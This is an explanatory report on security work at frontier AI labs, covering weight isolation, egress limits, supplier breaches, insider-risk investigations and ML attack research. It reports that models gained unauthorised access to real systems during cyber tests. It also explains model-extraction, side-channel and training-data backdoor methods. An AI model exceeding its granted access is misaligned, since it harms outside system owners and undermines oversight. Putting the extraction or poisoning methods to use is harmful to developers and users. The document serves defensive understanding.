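Infrastructure security engineers limit how far an intruder can get or a mistake can spread by dividing the network into segments and controlling which programs can communicate. Anthropic and OpenAI both want people who know Kubernetes, which distributes programs across many machines and can be configured to isolate those programs from each other. OpenAI's infrastructure team also secures the physical machines and their firmware, the built-in software that runs first when a computer starts.

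Speed matters much more in an AI training cluster than in an office network. Anthropic hires operating-system specialists to harden its machines against sophisticated attacks while maintaining the performance that training requires. If a new security check slows every machine in a $1 billion cluster by 2%, the company in effect loses $20 million worth of hardware, and researchers will expect the security benefit to justify that loss.

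The most ambitious work is at Anthropic, where security labs engineers build prototypes for doing research in near-complete isolation. Each project lasts about six months, with criteria set in advance for when to stop. The engineers work alongside the teams that train and serve models, and record exactly where those teams' normal work breaks down. Projects may fail, and Anthropic treats failure as useful information. By October 2026, the company had identified which systems would take longest to change before it could cut its operations off from outside networks, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting them into its working systems.

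Isolation also has to stop AI models from reaching outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This timing suggests that Anthropic had not noticed the intrusions when they happened.

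Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) counts three such incidents and explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. This made isolation more important, but it failed because of a simple mistake between two organisations. Poor isolation in a bank's software tests may leak some data, but at an AI company the program being tested may look for ways into other systems.

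### Limits on outgoing data

Engineers cap how fast data can leave the secure environment that holds the weights, and security systems can block unusual increases in traffic. Most of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls follow practices established elsewhere, but the company considers this cap more specific to protecting weights. In 2025, it called its first version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing a model unnoticed became very difficult even for an attacker who already had extensive access to its systems.

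The time it takes to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate, so a thief copying a 2-terabyte file at 10 gigabits a second needs about 27 minutes. The next table shows the copying time at lower rates, and how much a thief would have copied if the security team noticed after two days. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's real limits.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Copied after two days |
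|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | The whole file |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | The whole file |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 1,728 gigabytes (86%) |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 173 gigabytes (under 9%) |

If a team takes two days to notice a theft, it will have lost less than a tenth of the file at the lowest rate, and that part is probably of little use without the rest. At ten times that rate, it will have lost most of the file. Even a low limit does little to protect the file if nobody is monitoring for theft.

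The calculation also assumes that the thief needs all 2 terabytes. Companies often make compressed versions of their models because these are cheaper to run. If a useful version takes up only 500 gigabytes, a thief can copy it out in under six days at 1 megabyte a second, and a two-day delay lets 35% of it out. Engineers therefore have to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. They also have to apply it to the combined rate across all routes, since a thief using ten routes at 1 megabyte a second each would take data out ten times as fast.

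A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a storage device or stealing a copy kept outside the secure environment. An insider with permission to change the limit could raise it. An intruder could also sabotage a model, or run it on the company's own machines, without moving the file. The limit would barely delay the theft of algorithmic insights.

Even so, Anthropic found that preparing to restrict outgoing data also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out what was leaving its systems and why.

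### Serving customers

A transfer limit that suits a storage system becomes awkward once the model goes on sale, because the company has to deliver the weights to new data centres. At 1 megabyte a second, each delivery would take more than three weeks. The company needs a faster approved route, which becomes an obvious target for attackers. Exceptions like this are a general problem in security. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it still had work to do on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

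The company also has to send answers to its customers. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, would send out 4 terabytes of text daily. That is twice the size of the weights file and averages about 46 megabytes a second. A company-wide limit of 1 megabyte a second would block almost all of this traffic, so engineers have to separate customer traffic from everything else and monitor it differently.

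In one of Anthropic's newer projects, engineers built a prototype that runs on the live service customers use and checks whether answers really came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, they added cryptographic signatures to all internal token traffic, which have already revealed one very rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic says the aim is to be sure that nobody has altered the stream of tokens. In principle, the same check should make it harder to disguise stolen data as a model's answers.

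Cloud security engineers do most of the work at this stage. A team at Anthropic builds controls for weights, customer data and training data across several clouds. When another company hosts its models, Anthropic requires equivalent protections, including approval by several people, logs, penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and defences against insiders, but Anthropic's engineers cannot run those protections themselves.

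### Suppliers and the Cathedral test

Outside software enters an AI company in two ways. Engineers build products and experiments on other people's code, and staff use other companies' tools for sales, hiring and meetings.

Developer-security engineers are responsible for the first route. Anthropic scans the outside code it uses, verifies software packages, and signs the programs it builds so that its machines can check where they came from. Researchers make this harder because they want to try new open-source tools quickly and they exchange model files all the time. Some common formats for these files can hide code that runs when a computer opens them. The duties in Anthropic's February posting include designing safe ways to store and load data.

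Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* notes that most open-source projects make no commitment to maintain a high level of security, and recommends that other companies use a tool that scores each project automatically. It also advises them to ask their suppliers how they are preparing for faster, AI-assisted attacks.

Anthropic's own supplier problem became clear in October 2026. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report on Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. In under 12 hours they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI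 models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws.

Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed its significance. It told the newspaper that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

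According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. The company informed federal officials and disabled the affected tools until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed them. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty rules and not accurately disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

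Both companies have something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, had less at stake and reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that managing outside applications connected to company systems is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done better. If Anthropic's account is right, the 12-hour figure excludes the days of failed attempts that came first.

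As far as anyone has shown, the barrier between Anthropic's office systems and its weights held. But the controls were designed to protect the weights, a very large file, and did not protect secrets stored elsewhere. Slack messages about unreleased models may contain algorithmic insights, and a foreign intelligence service could use salary details to choose which employees to approach.

Corporate security engineers protect a company's laptops, phones and everyday software. Two months before the report, Anthropic advertised for one. The duties include reviewing outside software and controlling the permissions that let one application read another's data. The engineer is also expected to find ways for colleagues to keep working when a security control gets in their way. This is difficult at a fast-growing company, because each team wants new tools and each tool gives attackers another possible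 way in.

### Noticing an intrusion and responding

Detection engineers look for signs that the other controls have failed. Anthropic collects security logs centrally, analyses them automatically and sends alerts about suspicious activity. It also sets up decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any access to one is worth investigating. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* helps protect the company's most sensitive assets, and a separate role, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, covers threats from people with legitimate access.

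Much of this work depends on knowing what normal activity looks like, which is hard at an AI company because research is irregular. An employee who copies terabytes of data at night and starts a thousand machines may be running an experiment, while the same activity at a bank would probably mean something is wrong. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data help because they leave fewer legitimate ways to reach the model weights, so other attempts stand out more.

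By January 2027, Anthropic aims to expand its records to cover all its critical AI development, keep them centrally, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It calls this "eyes on everything". This would address the gap that the agents on the sensitive cluster exposed. But a detailed central record of how a company builds its models would be worth stealing, so engineers will have to guard it about as carefully as the weights.

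After an alert, incident responders have to find out what happened, cut off the intruder and close the route the intruder used. In the Mythos Preview case that The Next Web reported, Anthropic took up to 90 minutes to cut off the contractors. That is fast by ordinary standards, but at 10 gigabits a second it is long enough to copy a 2-terabyte file three times. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would get 5.4 gigabytes, about 0.3% of the file. The thief may also have more time than that, because the theft may start well before anyone at the company finds out.

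An AI company needs to test its security controls before an attacker does. Anthropic uses outside penetration testers and auditors, and an early audit led to what the company called important suggestions for improving the design of its ASL-3 controls. It also holds security certifications such as ISO 27001. These are useful evidence of orderly management, but many ordinary companies hold them too, and they are little evidence that a company could stop a well-resourced attempt to steal its model weights.

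### Staffing and experience

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, a category loose enough to include people who also do other work. That was barely within the 5–10% Anthropic had expected to need. Some of these jobs involve little engineering. For example, programme managers turn the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework into projects, and coordinate research, infrastructure and compliance teams to finish them on tight schedules.

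The engineering jobs are mostly for experienced people. Anthropic's senior software security role requires at least eight years of software engineering, deep security expertise and a record of leading complex projects independently. The company describes the work as "largely greenfield", so the new hire will design much of the system from scratch. Its security labs role requires seven years of experience, including some spent building prototypes or doing applied research. Its corporate security job sets no minimum years of experience, but applicants are expected to have hands-on experience securing devices and be able to build internal tools. OpenAI's principal-level infrastructure security role is for someone who can set technical direction for services such as authentication.

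None of the three Anthropic jobs requires experience in machine learning. For the labs role, it is an advantage to have worked with the systems that train and run models, or to be familiar with classified or otherwise isolated networks. An engineer could have learned the required skills, such as programming, managing identities and securing large computer systems, at a bank or a cloud provider.

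## Insider-risk and counterintelligence work

Limits on outgoing data don't stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a competitor in conversation. Insider-risk staff deal with the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether by choice, under pressure or by mistake. Counterintelligence staff try to stop foreign intelligence services from recruiting a company's employees or getting their own people hired. The two jobs overlap at AI companies because, when an employee copies documents for no obvious reason, an investigator rarely knows at the start whether a government, a competitor or no one else is behind it.

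### Why people are the weak point

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, in the same nine categories that RAND had used for model weights. Six of the vectors are new, and five of those depend on people or on what an onlooker can see and hear: former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation), surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks insights.

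These insights are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A company that stole a year of a rival's ideas, and had the staff to use them, could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips. It could also use those ideas in every later model, while stolen weights would give it only one model.

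The 20 experts RAND consulted through a workshop in May 2025 consistently ranked human intelligence as the most important kind of threat. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit several attack vectors, including former employees and staff who are tricked. These attacks work mainly because the company has made a mistake. Many leaks may involve no spy, since an employee can reveal too much in a conference talk or a chat with friends.

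The panel was small, and its members came mostly from security. Three specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so their concern about spies is unsurprising. But their conclusion doesn't depend on their backgrounds, because anyone who understands an insight could reveal it.

*Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the threat-intelligence company Intel 471 analysed 85 records of criminals trading in insider access, and that 45 of them were attempts at recruitment. Recruiters offered payment per task, a share of the proceeds, or a fee for introducing someone else. Some wanted people to apply for a job at a chosen company and then misuse their access. Technology companies came up in 17 of the leads, slightly fewer than transport companies. The analysis suggests that thieves can advertise for insiders, but the sample is too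 small to show how common this is, and many of the criminals wanted help with fraud or diverted shipments.

### Compartments and their cost to research

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person can access only what their work needs. RAND treats it as the central principle for protecting insights. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. A company can choose different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

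| Level | How the company divides information | Examples of what changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Security software on key devices |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Screening of new hires, spot checks, behaviour monitoring, no personal devices for AI research |
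| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications, checks on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Government clearance or equivalent vetting, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

The levels are cumulative. RAND thinks companies can reach ISL3 while operating much like security-conscious defence contractors. The top two levels would change how research works. At ISL4, employees could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company would require them to take holidays, partly so that irregularities come to light while they are away. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. At ISL5, the company would not make security exceptions even to get a critical system running again.

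Suppose 300 researchers all know ten important training methods. A spy who recruits any one of them can get all ten. If the company puts each method in its own compartment of 30 people, a recruit can give away only one. The same limit applies to a foreign agent who gets hired. But a researcher who could improve one method by borrowing from another may never learn that the other exists. Someone needs access to several compartments to spot such connections, and a spy would gain the most by recruiting that person.

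AI tools make it harder to keep information compartmentalized. An internal assistant with access to the company's whole codebase may answer a question with material that the person asking is not allowed to see. The engineers who set an assistant's permissions therefore need to hold it to the same boundaries as the people who use it.

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong protection would slow work, but they differed over whether the protection was worth the lost productivity for a particular company. The panel included only one AI researcher, so the people whose work would be slowed most had little say in that judgment.

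Companies have begun to build some of these divisions into their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, as Constantin relayed from the *Financial Times*. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These physical barriers guard against casual access but fall far short of the separation RAND describes at ISL4.

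### Checking people before they join

Screening starts with checking that applicants are who they say they are. In the filing for its stock-market listing, which Constantin quoted, Anthropic said that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees. The statement about false applicants is better evidence than a warning about the future, because it describes something that had already happened. Companies list possible risks generously in such filings because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

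Michael Evanoff, a former US assistant secretary of state for diplomatic security, recommends that companies that matter to national security run background checks on applicants, look at their finances and social connections, review their social media, and sometimes give them a polygraph (Tuddenham 2026, *Bodyguards aren't enough*). US law bars most private employers from requiring a polygraph, and the test is unreliable. Evanoff is now chief security officer at Verkada, which sells physical security products, so he has some interest in companies taking these threats seriously.

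Checks of this kind can catch a false identity or an invented career, but are much less useful against an employee with a genuine background whom an intelligence service approaches two years into the job. Evanoff therefore also recommends periodic checks on existing staff, including their finances, since debt can make someone easier to bribe or blackmail.

### From an alert to a referral

After someone joins, the company relies mostly on three kinds of software. A central log system, usually called security information and event management (SIEM), collects records from across the company so that an investigator can search them together. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks for sensitive data going somewhere it shouldn't, such as a personal email account. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software models what each person or program normally does and raises an alert when that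 changes.

All three produce false alarms. DLP may flag an employee who emails home a payslip or uploads a public dataset. Behaviour analytics may flag unusual activity caused by a new project, a conference deadline or a baby that keeps someone up at night. A log system applies rules that people write, and a careless rule can produce hundreds of alerts a day.

A hypothetical investigation starts with a researcher who usually opens about 20 internal documents a day but opens 400 in one weekend, all about a training method her team does not use. The behaviour-monitoring software raises an alert on Monday.

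The investigator begins with the logs, because searching them does not disturb anyone. They show whether the researcher was in the building, whether she used her own laptop, and whether she copied the documents or only read them. If her account was active in two distant cities at once, someone may have stolen her password, which would make her a victim. The investigator also asks personnel staff whether her job has changed. If she moved to a new team on Friday and spent the weekend catching up, the investigator can close the case within an hour.

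Suppose instead that she has not changed teams, and DLP shows that she tried to send 50 of the documents to a personal account. Personnel staff know that she resigned last week to join a competitor. The same alert now looks much more serious. Company lawyers decide what the investigator may lawfully search, which is especially important for a personal phone, and make sure that nobody deletes the relevant records. IT staff prepare to cut off her access. If they do it too early, she will realize that the company is watching, but waiting gives her time to take more.

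The interview usually comes late for the same reason. Investigators use it to test the evidence as well as to get an admission. She may say that her manager asked her to write a handover, which the investigator can check. If the check doesn't support her explanation, the company can discipline her, sue her or refer the case to the police or the FBI. An employer can dismiss someone on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. A company that refers a case also gives up control over what happens next, including how much becomes public.

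### Why most alerts concern innocent staff

Very few employees steal secrets, so even a fairly accurate system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing information this year, and its software flags 80% of the thieves and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 4 thieves and about 100 innocent employees.

The software flags 4 of the 5 thieves and about 100 of the 4,995 innocent employees, so about 96% of its alerts are wrong. If each of the roughly 104 cases takes ten hours, one investigator will spend about six months of the year on them, nearly all of it on innocent people.

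The next table shows what happens if the company improves the software or looks for a second sign of theft.

| Change | Thieves flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Software catches every thief | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Investigator also requires a second sign, which half of thieves and 5% of innocent staff show | 2 | 5 | 29% |

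Cutting false alarms changes the odds a great deal, while catching more thieves barely changes them. Requiring a second sign also makes a large difference, which is why investigators spend so much time comparing logs, but it lets two more thieves escape. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, which is often untrue. For example, a researcher writing a handover may read many old documents and copy many of them for the same innocent reason. In that case the second sign adds much less than it does in the table.

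If only one employee in 5,000 is a thief, fewer than 1% of the original alerts are right. It therefore makes more sense for an investigator to treat an alert as a reason to spend a few minutes checking than as an accusation.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In the best-documented recent case at an AI company, OpenAI's countermeasures team searched a San Francisco conference room where executives often held sensitive discussions and found a recording device, according to Tuddenham. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and in a USB port on the back of a television. Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the room had no security camera when someone installed the device.

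Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent. Their allegations, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), show how investigators put separate records together:

- OpenAI found the device on about 30 September 2026 and concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September.
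- Before that date, Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The complaint also cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder.
- Cameras elsewhere allegedly showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it.
- On 5 October he allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag that he had allegedly left in another room, and found his wallet and a similar recorder.
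- The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

A record of someone asking where a meeting room is would be nearly useless as evidence on its own, because many employees ask that. The second recorder, if the allegation is right, is much stronger evidence because few innocent people carry one. The chatbot prompts are a fairly new kind of record. Employees now ask AI tools about almost everything, so an employer that keeps their questions has a detailed account of what they were thinking about.

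OpenAI used its own models to analyse the device and work out where it came from. It dismissed Alfozan and told Tucker it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in an executive meeting room might still have picked up algorithmic insights and plans that were never written down.

The evidence about who might have wanted the recordings is much weaker. On 19 October a judge ordered Alfozan held. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* that prosecutors claimed he was days away from flying to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived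 in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan pays half and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).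 The next day they asked the court to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December that he was free on bond and that a hearing on the request was due that afternoon.

The charge concerns only the recorder. Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets when they think they can prove it, as the U.S. Attorney's Office did in its *Indictment* (2026) of other defendants in the same federal district that February. Investigators can sometimes establish within days what a person did, but still not know months later who they did it for.

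### The investigators' jobs

OpenAI's main job of this kind is senior global security investigator. The investigator runs complicated cases that can last months and looks for threats that have not yet set off an alert. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese account of recent job postings, describes evidence scattered across logs, seized or company-owned devices, access records, public sources and interviews. The investigator works with personnel, legal and IT staff, and with law enforcement if necessary. The job also includes checking hardware, software and suppliers.

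Applicants need at least eight years of relevant investigative experience, a degree in criminal justice or cybersecurity, and a US security clearance. They must also be able to write their own complex searches of security data. In early 2024, OpenAI sought an ordinary insider-risk investigator with three years of experience. The higher requirements fit a company whose focus has widened from mainly careless employees to include intelligence services.

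Anthropic divides the work between two jobs. One, the internal-risk investigator, protects the company's people first, and then its data and infrastructure. The investigator follows up on technical alerts, handles cases from start to finish, and conducts sensitive interviews with employees and others involved. The investigator also tries to find out whether an outsider is targeting an employee, who would then need help more than scrutiny. Anthropic expects the investigator to use Claude to speed up the work.

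According to Huxiu, Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer follows state-backed and criminal hacking groups, especially those that target AI companies and cloud servers, and analyses their malicious software and fake websites. The engineer uses the findings to write rules that detect the same methods on Anthropic's systems, and exchanges information with other companies and governments. Applicants need five years of experience, detailed knowledge of at least one major hacking group, and the ability to write reliable software in Python.

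A police detective could learn much of the internal-risk job but would struggle with the engineering one. Someone from a security operations team would have the opposite problem, because analyzing logs doesn't prepare a person to interview a frightened colleague. The two Anthropic roles also depend on each other. If the engineer learns that a foreign group is approaching AI researchers through fake recruiters, the investigator can warn staff and ask who has been contacted.

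A former FBI counterintelligence agent told Huxiu's source that approaches to employees start at conferences, over drinks, through business introductions or on dating apps. They seldom begin with a request for secrets. Employees usually notice these contacts before any software does, so investigators need them to report awkward conversations voluntarily. They will do that only if they think the report won't count against them.

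### Executives as targets

Compartments and access lists restrict senior executives least, because their jobs require broad knowledge of the company. An executive's relationship with a suspected foreign intelligence asset can harm the company even if the suspicion is wrong or no secrets are passed on.

Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on protecting Huang in its 2026 financial year. Bodyguards and secure cars help against violence, but not against a relationship the executive has chosen. Evanoff recommends that executives vary their routines, get a counterintelligence briefing before travelling abroad, and take borrowed laptops and phones to countries known for corporate espionage. These measures are cheap compared with a bodyguard, but they are quite inconvenient for a chief executive.

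Impostors can also exploit an executive's authority over staff. Evanoff told Tuddenham that people in controlled tests recognise fake live video only about half the time. An employee who gets an urgent video call from the chief executive asking for a confidential document therefore can't reliably tell from the face whether the call is real. A rule that staff must confirm such requests by calling a known phone number is more dependable, provided executives don't punish people for following it.

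A former head of security at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, said that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of someone compromising their executives, according to Huxiu. The figure is presumably a guess, but the problem is plausible because executives would have to approve their own monitoring.

### The case against monitoring

Researchers make progress by talking to each other, and many of the people who monitor them cannot easily tell a useful conversation from a leak. An employee who knows that a weekend of unusual reading will produce an alert may decide not to read. A company can easily underestimate the harm that security rules do to research, particularly at ISL4 and ISL5, because it can count the suspicious downloads it stops but not the ideas that its rules prevented.

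Needless investigations are also likely to fall unevenly on staff. Suppose 1,500 of 5,000 employees were born abroad and are exactly as honest as everyone else. A system that treats foreign travel and calls as suspicious might flag 4% of them (60 people) and 1% of their colleagues (35 people). Foreign-born employees would then be 30% of the staff but face 63% of the needless investigations. Investigators who look harder at one group also find more of its minor rule-breaking, and may take this as proof that the extra scrutiny was justified.

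These figures are invented. ISL4's rules on travel and relationships formally apply to everyone, but they are a small burden for someone whose family lives nearby and a much larger one for someone whose parents live in Shanghai or Riyadh. Frontier AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad, so driving them away could help a foreign competitor more than a stolen document would. Ignoring foreign ties altogether would also be unwise, because intelligence services do pressure people through their relatives. A reasonable compromise is to use such ties to decide who needs protection and advice, and to require evidence of suspicious conduct before opening a case.

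Whistleblowing is a harder problem. Someone collecting evidence of a safety failure and someone collecting secrets for a competitor may open the same documents and contact outsiders through the same encrypted app. Monitoring software cannot detect their motives, and the company that judges those motives may have a conflict of interest because it would be embarrassed if the evidence came out.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows how hard such a case can be to judge from outside. The company said its investigation found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.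 OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it, and has denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny leaking anything. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they disputed the dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. They also wrote that sudden dismissals were destroying the openness that OpenAI once valued.

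Later accounts add detail but don't settle the matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Huxiu relays reports that OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found chats with an outside safety researcher, whose messages had already disappeared. The missing messages prove very little, since people set messages to disappear for privacy as well as concealment. OpenAI and the researchers may both be right, since the three could have broken the company's rules and their dismissals could still discourage others from speaking to outside experts.

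RAND's levels place protected channels for whistleblowers at ISL2 and behaviour monitoring at ISL3, which suggests that a company should set up the channels first. If it buys monitoring software first, worried employees have a reason to take their concerns outside the company, and the company can then use the software to catch those who do.

Investigators also need limits, because they can read more about their colleagues than almost anyone else in the company can. A dishonest investigator would be an extremely useful recruit for a foreign intelligence service. A company can record every search its investigators make, require a second person to approve a search of someone's private messages, and have a lawyer outside the security team review cases that involve a safety complaint. These checks slow investigations, but they also protect honest investigators when an executive asks them to find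 out which employee has been talking to a journalist.

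## Researchers who combine machine learning and offensive security

Outsiders can attack an AI model without breaking in or getting help from a dishonest employee. A customer can work out facts about a model's internals from its answers, and a stranger can change its behaviour by posting documents online that the developer later collects as training data. Researchers who study these attacks combine machine learning with offensive security (attacking systems with permission).

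Expertise in only one of these fields leaves gaps. A penetration tester would check whether an outsider can reach the server that holds the weights, but may not know the mathematics of the model's last layer, which lets an attacker work out part of those weights from the server's ordinary answers. A machine-learning researcher knows the mathematics but may think of bad training data as random noise that more good data will dilute. An attacker's data isn't random, so more good data may not dilute it at all.

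### What answers and chips give away

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. Its last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a large table of weights, W, to get the scores, z = Wh. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 5,000 numbers, each set of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 5,000 columns of W. Someone who collects 5,000 sufficiently varied sets will find that every further set is a combination of those, and can infer the length of h. They can also work out W from the sets, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the scores.

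*JudgeStealer* (2026) says this limited variety is what makes it possible to steal a model's whole final layer. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used carefully designed queries to recover part of the weights of commercial language models, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). In the example above, W holds 500 million weights, or 0.05% of a model with a trillion. An attacker who recovered W would be far from having the whole model, but would have an exact copy of that part, obtained through a service the company sells.

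Companies have since made this harder. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026), commercial services typically return only the top 5 or 20 probabilities for each token. But attackers can still find out which model an application uses. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a tool that can identify the model from among 42 versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, which helps an attacker choose a suitable method.

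Hardware leaks information too. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered neural network weights from the electromagnetic radiation of the chip running the network. A chip uses slightly more energy when more of its stored bits change, and how many change depends on the weight it is multiplying. The researchers guessed a weight's value, calculated how energy use should vary across many known inputs, and compared this with their measurements. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so they could try them all and keep the best match.

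They attacked a two-layer image network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. Using a probe next to the chip and inputs they chose, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives the average number of measurements per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but both figures are far below the millions that an earlier attack needed.

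The basic method comes from cryptography, where researchers use it to extract secret keys. Some of the improvement came from knowing how neural networks and their chips work. A network multiplies the same weight by many different inputs, so each measurement holds several clues about that weight. The team combined three of these clues and identified one weight after about 10,000 measurements. A machine-learning researcher would probably not have thought to measure radiation, and a cryptographer who treated the chip as a sealed box would have missed this improvement.

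A frontier model has billions of times as many weights as that layer. The team also tried a more realistic target, a language model with about a billion weights running on a gaming graphics card, and detected the card's radiation from a metre away through glass. But recovering a single weight this way could take up to 2^44 guesses, about 18 trillion, and the team conceded that the required conditions may not be very practical. For now, the result matters more to people who design chips and data centres than to attackers.

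### Hidden behaviour planted through training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Training adjusts a model's weights to better predict the training text, so if a rare phrase always comes before a certain behaviour in that text, the model learns to connect the two. Further training on ordinary text does little to weaken the connection, because such text hardly ever contains the phrase.

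Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't establish that so few documents could plant a more complicated one.

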